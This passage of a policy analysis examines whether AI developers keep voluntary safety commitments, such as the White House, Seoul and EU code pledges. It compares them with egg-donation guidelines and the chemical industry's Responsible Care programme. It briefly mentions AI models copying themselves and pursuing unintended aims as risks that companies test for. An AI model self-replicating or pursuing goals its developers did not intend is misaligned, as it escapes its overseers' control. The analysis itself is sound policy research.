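| FDA donor rules | The FDA | No business doing the covered work | FDA inspectors | Warning letter, then an order to stop |
| ASRM guidelines, for clinics | ASRM | Clinics willing to stay out of SART | ASRM and SART, in part | Loss of membership |
| ASRM guidelines, for agencies | ASRM | Any agency | Nobody formally | Removal from the list, while there was one |
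| White House and Seoul commitments | Governments and signers; each company sets its own Seoul thresholds | Any developer | Nobody formally | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (from 2027) | Legislators choose the topics, developers write the framework | No large frontier developer within the law's reach | State officials, from developers' reports; whistleblowers in California | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York |
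| EU AI Act | The EU | No provider on the EU market | The AI Office, which can test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Any provider, but the Act still applies | The AI Office | None for declining; the Act's fines for breaching its duties |

A large developer in California must have a framework and report on it, just as a clinic must follow FDA rules. But it has more freedom over the framework's content than a listed agency had over donor pay, because ASRM wrote the agencies' rules.

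AI has no close equivalent of SART. The nearest is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members Wang and colleagues list as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have reputations to protect, but a developer can sell its models without joining, and most of the companies that signed the White House commitments are not on that list.

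## Do AI developers keep the commitments they make?

On average, the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments could show that they had done about half of what they promised. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had not published a full safety framework ten months after the deadline. Four leading developers published frameworks but have since weakened the most demanding promise in them, to pause if a model became too dangerous.

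### How the White House signers scored

Wang and colleagues built their 30 yes-or-no items from phrases in the commitments themselves, with two to seven items for each commitment. They searched manually and with an AI search tool for documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and disregarded leaks, press reports and other people's analysis. A company scored 1 on an item if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 if they didn't show this or the search found no documents. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

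For example, OpenAI scored 66.7% for securing model weights because it passed two of the commitment's three items. It passed on cybersecurity because it had described secure research environments that protect the weights, and on limiting access because it had described an internal service that controls which staff can reach them. It failed the third item, a programme for detecting insider threats, because the researchers found no evidence of one.

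Anthropic got the same score as OpenAI but failed a different item. Its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme, which earned it the point that OpenAI missed, but described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning access to model weights. Each company lost its point over what it had written down, so the scores don't show how much their security differed.

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items (83.3%), the most of any company, and Apple satisfied four (13.3%). Wang and colleagues reported a mean of 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025 and 53.3% in the body of the longer version.

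The paper also gives two averages for securing model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which receives full marks by default in the detailed scores because the researchers did not believe it develops frontier models. Giving it zero instead lowers the average to 16.7%. Leaving it out would be more sensible than either and gives 17.8%, though the average is low in all three cases.

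Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed in July 2024, only about five months before evidence collection ended. Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap between the first two groups, because both had more than 15 months to publish something. They suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better.

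The scores fit membership of the Frontier Model Forum better than the date of signing. Six of the seven first signers belonged to the Forum, and they averaged 74.4%. Inflection, the only first signer outside it, scored 36.7%, which is below the average for the September group. Membership itself served as evidence for up to two of the 30 items, on sharing information with other companies, but this explains less than seven percentage points of the almost 34-point gap between members and everyone else. The members were also among the biggest developers, with the most staff to write the documents that earned points.

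### What a zero means

A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as a company that broke the promise. The study therefore measures disclosure as well as conduct, although only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some signers may have complied without leaving public evidence. A company might have a good reason not to publish details of its security, because they could help a thief.

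Other scores are too generous. Anthropic made no models that generate images or sound, so it received all four points for watermarking. The average score for that commitment was 92.2%, but only 83.9% among the eight companies that made such models.

Because of these defaults, the overall averages say less than the scores for particular commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What a zero probably means |
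|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 64% | A breach, because the promise was to publish |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Usually a breach, because outsiders need to know about a reward |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Unclear, because a company can test a model without describing the tests |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Not much, because secrecy may be prudent |

The best evidence of broken promises is in the companies' public reporting. The signers agreed that their reports should include the safety evaluations they conducted, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for doing so. The researchers gave Nvidia a zero even though its technical report included safety results, because none of them covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That is a strict reading of the promise, which let companies leave out anything it would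 be irresponsible to disclose.

Wang and colleagues judged vaguer promises leniently, giving credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against the promise. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

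A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they already had a reason to do so because they wanted to sell them. Wang and colleagues scored only signers and had no scores from before the signing, so they could not tell which companies had changed their practices and which had always behaved this way. Similarly, the audits of egg-donation agencies did not show whether an agency that didn't pay for traits had stopped because of the guidelines or had never done so.

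### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a signer published its framework by the February 2025 deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks a month after the deadline, so at most twelve of the twenty signers met it.

The count was the same in December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signers and from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. Six signers had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies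 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of twenty signers. That seems right for IBM but a little harsh on Samsung.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signers. By July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their frameworks were then seventeen months overdue, although the companies could largely choose what to put in them.

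Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise, because the Seoul text also specified what the framework should contain. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns against corner-cutting by AI companies, checked the original sixteen signers nine days after the deadline and judged that ten had failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, though both appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks. The group gave six companies an F, and its best grade was Anthropic's B-. These grades reflect one campaign group's opinion of what counts as an adequate threshold, whereas checking whether a company published anything requires much less judgment.

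### What independent graders think of the frameworks

Two organisations have since graded the frameworks in more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations from the framework. One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, and the median was zero. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it.

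Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculate that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so higher scores are possible.

The scores measure how good the promises are, not whether companies kept them, but vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a promise was kept. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company hasn't defined an unacceptable level of risk, it is hard to show that the company has exceeded it.

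The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

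The table compares the grades for safety frameworks with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous winter.

| Company | Framework grade, winter 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D- |
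| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

(The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Its score of 2.28 sits just below the value of a C+, so nothing much depends on which is right.)

Both graders have interests in the subject. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a conference talk, SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), mentioned that his organisation co-wrote the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies it grades. SaferAI's criteria also follow a risk-management approach that Campos and others proposed, so a company that prefers another approach would lose marks. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call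 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could do badly on both indicators while keeping all its commitments.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts on the panel have strong concerns about advanced AI. These concerns may make the grades harsh for every company, but they give no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Mistral. A bigger problem is that the two gradings overlap. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, so their agreement that Anthropic has the best framework is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. Neither grader could check from inside a company whether it does what it describes, and the institute admits that it had to assume the companies' official reports were truthful.

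### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's framework grade went up between the two editions of the index, although the company had dropped its best-known promise by the second. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

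Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the company's conduct easier to check but gave the company more discretion over that conduct. It took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced version 2.2, of May 2025, the last under the old system. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute say Anthropic retreated from a commitment to pause alone to "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do. The new text has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". It also has features the graders like, including regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. These additions probably explain the better grade.

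When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. It said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. PC Gamer put the reasoning more bluntly in its headline, saying a pause is "basically pointless when everybody else is blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically stated that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it could not later change, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

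A reader's reply to the same essay on another forum is more damaging. He writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. This is one man's recollection of private conversations, but if it is accurate, Anthropic's staff were claiming credit for a stronger promise than the company had put in writing. An egg-donation agency that quoted only the convenient half of ASRM's guidelines did something similar, although donors could look up the other half.

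Anthropic kept some of the old policy's promises before replacing it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", still credits it with putting in place the safeguards required at the policy's third level and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he adds that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

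OpenAI's April 2025 framework already let it relax its requirements in response to a rival's unsafe release. The reasoning is presumably that holding back achieves less once another developer has released a dangerous system. That is reasonable for a single decision, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but the more careless the rival is, the lower that standard becomes. If several developers adopted the same clause, one release with almost no safeguards could let all of them reduce their own to only slightly more. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening and find that several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

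Google DeepMind has widened its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers think the company has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. They could not tell which body in the company can halt a release without the executives' agreement. They say Meta has also backed away from pausing.

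*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) states that signers' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes publicly, so a company that openly weakens its framework doesn't necessarily break the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a log of changes. Anthropic does publish such a log. It is less clear whether a company may drop a promise not to develop a model, because the Seoul text itself contains such a promise. A company that goes ahead because a rival has done so might follow its own framework and still break the Seoul promise.

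Some developers have since said they would support a pause if others joined. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced this within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said much the same. Their offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. A joint pause may well reduce the danger more than one company stopping alone, but these conditions mean none of the three would break its word by continuing while the others continue.

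### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

The simplest case is Mistral, which promised to publish a framework but has not done so, though the deadline has passed. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest score of the nine companies in its index. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. It argued that because anyone can download its models, businesses can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can scrutinise the models independently.

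That is a fair criticism of some of the index's indicators, but it doesn't excuse the missing document. Mistral made the same Seoul promise as every other signer, and Nvidia, which has also released model weights, still wrote a framework. Mistral seems to have faced few consequences for the breach beyond bad grades and some bad press.

Other allegations are harder to settle. A year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, the news site Transformer collected several in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the site that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger that the commitments specifically mention. Meta more or less conceded this, replying that it did not test for self-replication as such but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities,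 which could be a precursor. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft and Meta zero for the range of risks their red-teaming covered, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed.

Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, covered problems with its software but not with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, saying that it had expanded the scheme to include model issues. The two assessments more likely differ about how much a bounty must cover than reflect a change in the scheme, because the document that Wang and colleagues cite is from 2023, before Stein-Perlman's complaint. Stein-Perlman thought the promise so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

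An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company squeezed testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said, in remarks repeated by Transformer. If this is true, OpenAI treated the tests as a formality. But the White House commitments set no minimum time for testing and did not require companies to delay a release over the results, so a company could rush its tests and still comply.

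California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but a complaint under the law would run into the same difficulty with wording. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a framework promised only "appropriate" testing, a one-week test would be hard to challenge.

### Broken, hidden and rewritten promises

These cases involve three different failures. Mistral did not do what it promised, and Anthropic changed its promise. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about them may have kept its promise, but outsiders cannot tell. The egg-donation audits could detect some of these failures much better than others.

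| Failure | Could the egg-donation audits detect it? |
|---|---|
| Not doing what was promised | Yes, where the breach was in an advertisement |
| Keeping a promise where nobody can see | No |
| Rewriting the promise | Only by comparing editions of ASRM's guidelines |

Agencies that paid more for certain traits usually had to advertise this to attract donors who had them, so anyone could see the breach on their websites, as they could a missing health warning. AI developers have little reason to advertise that they skipped a test. Their closest equivalents to these public breaches are missing documents, such as Mistral's framework or the safety evaluations that eleven signers of the White House commitments failed to report adequately.

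The audits in the two fields treated missing information about conduct that the public cannot observe in opposite ways. Keehn and colleagues counted egg-donation websites that did not mention paying for traits as compliant, while Wang and colleagues gave AI companies a zero if they did not mention an insider threat programme. The egg-donation audits therefore probably overstate compliance with the rule on traits. The survey of SART clinics also suggests this, because more clinics admitted to varying their pay than showed it online. Wang and colleagues probably understate compliance on security, so comparing the percentages does not show that egg-donation clinics keep their commitments better than AI developers do.

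Neither audit could verify what happened inside the organizations, because policy documents don't show who has access to a model's weights and advertisements don't show whether a clinic limited each donor to six cycles. The outside reviews in Anthropic's new policy might give its risk reports some of the scrutiny that FDA inspections give clinics' records, although Anthropic wrote the rules for choosing the reviewers.

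Agencies and clinics could not rewrite the guidelines they had accepted. An agency that disliked the $10,000 ceiling could ignore it or leave the list, but it could not publish a new version with a higher ceiling. Only ASRM could change the rule, and when it did, the change applied to everyone at once. Lake and colleagues' audit still missed the change.

The same mistake would be much easier to make with AI, because each developer revises its own rules and some do so often. METR's *Published company policies* shows four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, and Anthropic put a fifth, version 3.4, into effect on July 8. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and published in October 2025. An audit of Anthropic's policy that took as long would have to state which version it tested, and the company might have revised the policy several times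 by the time the audit was published.

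## Do the less careful developers stay out?

Careless AI developers have signed voluntary commitments about as readily as careful ones when nobody checks the signers. Mistral and xAI both signed at Seoul, and each got an overall F in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a regulator, and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters. Research on other industries suggests that checking affects who joins, but the evidence that it also improves conduct is mixed.

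### Small developers and careless ones

A "weaker" developer can mean a smaller or less capable one, or one with poor safety practices. These groups overlap only partly. A start-up with thirty staff may test its models carefully but have nobody free to write a safety framework. A rich company may have a good framework and still rush its tests.

The most important company for a scheme to include is a capable one that takes risks. A scheme that leaves out only companies whose models are far behind the best misses little of the danger, at least until one of them catches up. In egg donation, it is similarly unclear which kind of agency stayed out. An unlisted agency could have been a tiny business that never read SART's letter or a large one that wanted to pay above the ceiling.

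Careful and careless developers may both find it expensive to comply. Some costs of a programme to catch insider threats hardly depend on a company's size, so they take up a larger share of a small company's budget, however careful it is. A careless company has more to change. Knowing that a developer found a scheme too expensive is therefore not enough to tell whether it is careful or careless.

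### A scheme with four firms

Suppose four firms would each gain 10 from a scheme's good name, but differ in what full compliance would cost them.

| Firm | Cost of full compliance | Net gain if it signs and complies | Net gain if it signs, ignores the rules and nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| D | 30 | −20 | 10 |

If someone reliably checks compliance and enforces it, A and B join and comply, while C and D stay out. If nobody checks, all four can sign without complying. A and B may behave well anyway, but the scheme gives them no reason to.

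Checking compliance therefore reduces empty signing but leads some firms to opt out. In this example, it halves the membership and raises the number of firms with a reason to comply from none to two. A minister who judged a summit by the number of signatures would prefer the unchecked version, even though it achieves nothing.

The gain of 10 is a simplification. In *Green Clubs*, Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members share a reputation that outsiders can't use. That reputation should lose value once customers learn that members ignore the rules, so A and B would lose along with C and D. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* warns that free riding may even cause firms to leave and the scheme to collapse.

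Real checking is also imperfect. Suppose the scheme catches and expels a cheating developer with probability *q*, and the developer then loses the 10. Signing and cheating is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, and complying is worth 10 minus the cost. A complies only if *q* is above 40%, and B only if it is above 80%. Unless detection is certain, C and D sign and cheat, because expulsion leaves them no worse off than if they had never joined.

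C and D will stay out only if the expected loss from cheating is greater than the value of the good name they would gain by joining. If a developer that cheats would lose 50 when caught and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, its expected loss is 12.5, which is enough to keep C and D out and to make complying the better choice for A and B. SART's threat to its listed agencies was much weaker than this, because an agency removed from the list lost only free advertising that unlisted agencies never had.

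Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme to attract the firms that most need its good name and least deserve it. The example so far has none, because all four firms gain equally from joining an unchecked scheme. But a firm with a bad record may gain more from a respectable label. Suppose dues are 5, and the label is worth 3 to A, which has a good reputation, and 20 to D, which has just had an accident. With no checks, D joins and A doesn't, so the scheme attracts the less careful firm.

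### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best-known test of these ideas concerns Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, created this programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

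The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no targets, so each company set its own, much as AI developers now set their own thresholds. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

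King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a relatively benign one like isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

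Firms that polluted more than expected and firms in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members. Members also tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known each firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. These findings fit the theory fairly well, because a well-known chemical company has a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation and a dirty one can use membership to look more responsible.

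The programme's members were dirtier than the rest of the industry, but it isn't clear that adverse selection into the programme was the cause. The association required all its members to take part, as SART requires its clinics to follow ASRM's guidelines. Most of the 130 firms in the programme in 1990 presumably belonged to the association already, and may have joined it for its lobbying. By 1996 there were 160 participants, and King and Lenox found little evidence that the newcomers differed from existing members, or that clean firms were leaving to avoid being linked with dirty ones.

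The results on conduct were also disappointing. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and did so faster after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members sped up. In King and Lenox's main statistical model, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, though a difference is hard to detect this way when so few firms joined or left.

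King and Lenox conclude that opportunism overcame the pressure that members put on one another. They also mention a more generous reading, that Responsible Care drew public attention to the firms outside it and pushed them to improve. They admit that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the effect of who chose to join. A company joins as a whole, but its plants face different local conditions. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs Dow less, but those rules don't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. They used such facts about a firm's other plants to predict membership, then compared pollution at plants that were otherwise alike. They found no reduction from membership, and their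 final estimate was that it raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The method assumes that a cleaner process in New Jersey doesn't make it easier to clean up the Louisiana plant, which is debatable when both have the same owner.

### Schemes with expulsions or outside checks

Responsible Care alone can't show whether the lack of enforcement was to blame. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, using more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, and the cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

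The four-firm example predicts this, provided expulsion hurts the expelled firm. But Lenox offers the explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out others. For example, an association whose members are mostly clean may find it easier to vote out a dirty one.

Lenox also cautions against treating every outsider as careless. He distinguishes free riders, which neither join nor improve, from "loners", which improve without joining. A loner may have its own system that the scheme would disrupt, or may not want to be associated with worse firms.

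The most encouraging evidence for outside checking comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental effects. Independent certifiers verify that a facility meets the standard. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* studied thousands of American manufacturing facilities and found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records, which improved further after adopting it. The size and significance of these results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

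Responsible Care later provided a more direct test, because it made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

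These two studies seriously challenge the view that an auditor is enough. One likely explanation is what the auditors had to check. If the codes still set no limit on pollution, a company could have had every required procedure in place, passed its audit and emitted as much as before. Confirming that an AI developer follows its own safety framework could likewise change little if the framework is undemanding. The studies are less informative about who joins, because they measured emissions and accidents. Certification might have discouraged some careless firms from joining without changing how members behaved.

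In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. His and Lenox's main example is the nuclear industry. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute could therefore be shut down as well as lose its membership. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not be the only reason the scheme worked.

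### Who has signed the AI commitments

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary commitments as what actually governs the most capable AI systems. That understates the role of the new laws in California and the EU.

The table covers the main developers. The EU column shows the signatures the European Commission announced in August 2025, and a company can sign later.

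| Developer | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 onwards | EU code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere, IBM | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Nvidia | Signed | Signed | Not a signer |
| xAI | Not a signer | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Not a signer | Signed | Signed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI | Not a signer | Signed | Not a signer |
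| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |
| Reflection AI | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |

In most cases, a missing developer had not refused to join. The White House recruited the signers of its commitments itself, nearly all of them American, and added none after Apple in July 2024. xAI had announced its existence only nine days before the first seven companies signed. Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to release open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), was founded in 2024 and had little chance to join. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, was only a few months old in July 2023, though it could perhaps have joined the Seoul commitments later, as MiniMax and 01.AI did. The federal testing programme of 2026 doesn't accept open-weight models.

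The pattern partly fits the four-firm example. Nobody enforces the Seoul text, and developers with very different records signed it. The EU code is harder to sign without following, because the AI Office can ask whether a signer is complying, and two of the Seoul signers with middling or poor grades did not sign it in full.

Mistral doesn't fit this pattern, because it signed the EU code despite its poor record on the Seoul commitments. As a French company, it could hardly avoid the Act, so the code may have looked like the easiest way to show compliance. Signing also carried little risk in 2025, since the Commission could not use its enforcement powers for another year. Most of the smaller companies on the list could sign the entire code even more easily, because its most demanding part, the safety chapter, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

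### The reasons for refusing

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU code. He said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He argued that this would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

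Kaplan objected to the legal text and its economic effects, and he did not say that Meta's models needed no safeguards. If he was right that the code exceeds the Act, a company that declines to sign it avoids real obligations. But the Act still binds Meta, so its refusal is quite unlike an agency's decision to stay off SART's list.

Other companies, including Mistral, shared the complaint but signed the code anyway. In the same month, Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Dislike of the rules therefore can't fully explain Meta's refusal to sign.

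xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the code's safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright chapter was clearly an overreach. xAI therefore accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected those on transparency and copyright. Someone who counted it simply as a refuser would get its position on safety backwards, at least on paper.

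Makers of open-weight models have a further reason to be cautious about promising to keep risks below a threshold after release. A company that serves a model from its own computers can ban a dangerous user or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, it can do neither for copies already downloaded. This makes the promise harder to keep, even for a conscientious company.

### What Chinese developers have promised at home

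Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have explained publicly why they are missing from the Western lists. But in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed industry body. They promised to set up teams to manage safety risks, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on the safety of advanced AI.

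This reads much like the White House list and is about as hard to check. It is less demanding than the Seoul text because it doesn't include a commitment to publish thresholds at which companies would stop.

Chinese developers also face binding rules that the early American signers did not. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. These rules are largely about the content a model may generate, so they are a poor substitute for a policy on biological weapons or loss of control. But they may make a voluntary label less useful to a Chinese company, which must satisfy its home regulator with or without one.

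### Do signers behave better?

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most useful independent measure for this question because it grades both signers and non-signers. Seven of its nine companies signed at Seoul. The two non-signers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored worse on average than the signers in July 2026, but two signers, Mistral and xAI, scored no better than DeepSeek.

The companies divide more clearly by whether they signed all three texts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did (Google signed for DeepMind), and they have the three best grades. But nine companies are too few to support much of a statistical conclusion, and the three have much else in common, including large budgets and American or British headquarters. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Alibaba employs far more people than Anthropic.

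Timing is a bigger reason to doubt that the signatures deserve credit. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024. All three had therefore met the main commitment in the Seoul text before they signed it. Google DeepMind may have hurried to be ready for the summit, and if so the scheme deserves some credit. That is hard to believe of Anthropic, which published eight months earlier. The Seoul text was more likely a request for other companies to copy what the leaders were already doing.

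Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that self-selection can distort such comparisons in either direction. The gap between signers and non-signers exaggerates the effect of signing if developers sign because they already meant to behave well, and understates it if they sign because they are struggling and hope to learn from the others. A scheme can also influence companies outside it, as King and Lenox thought Responsible Care might have done. Alibaba never signed at Seoul, but its framework grade rose slightly between the two latest editions of the index. If its rivals' published frameworks contributed to that rise, comparing signers with non-signers would understate the scheme's effect.

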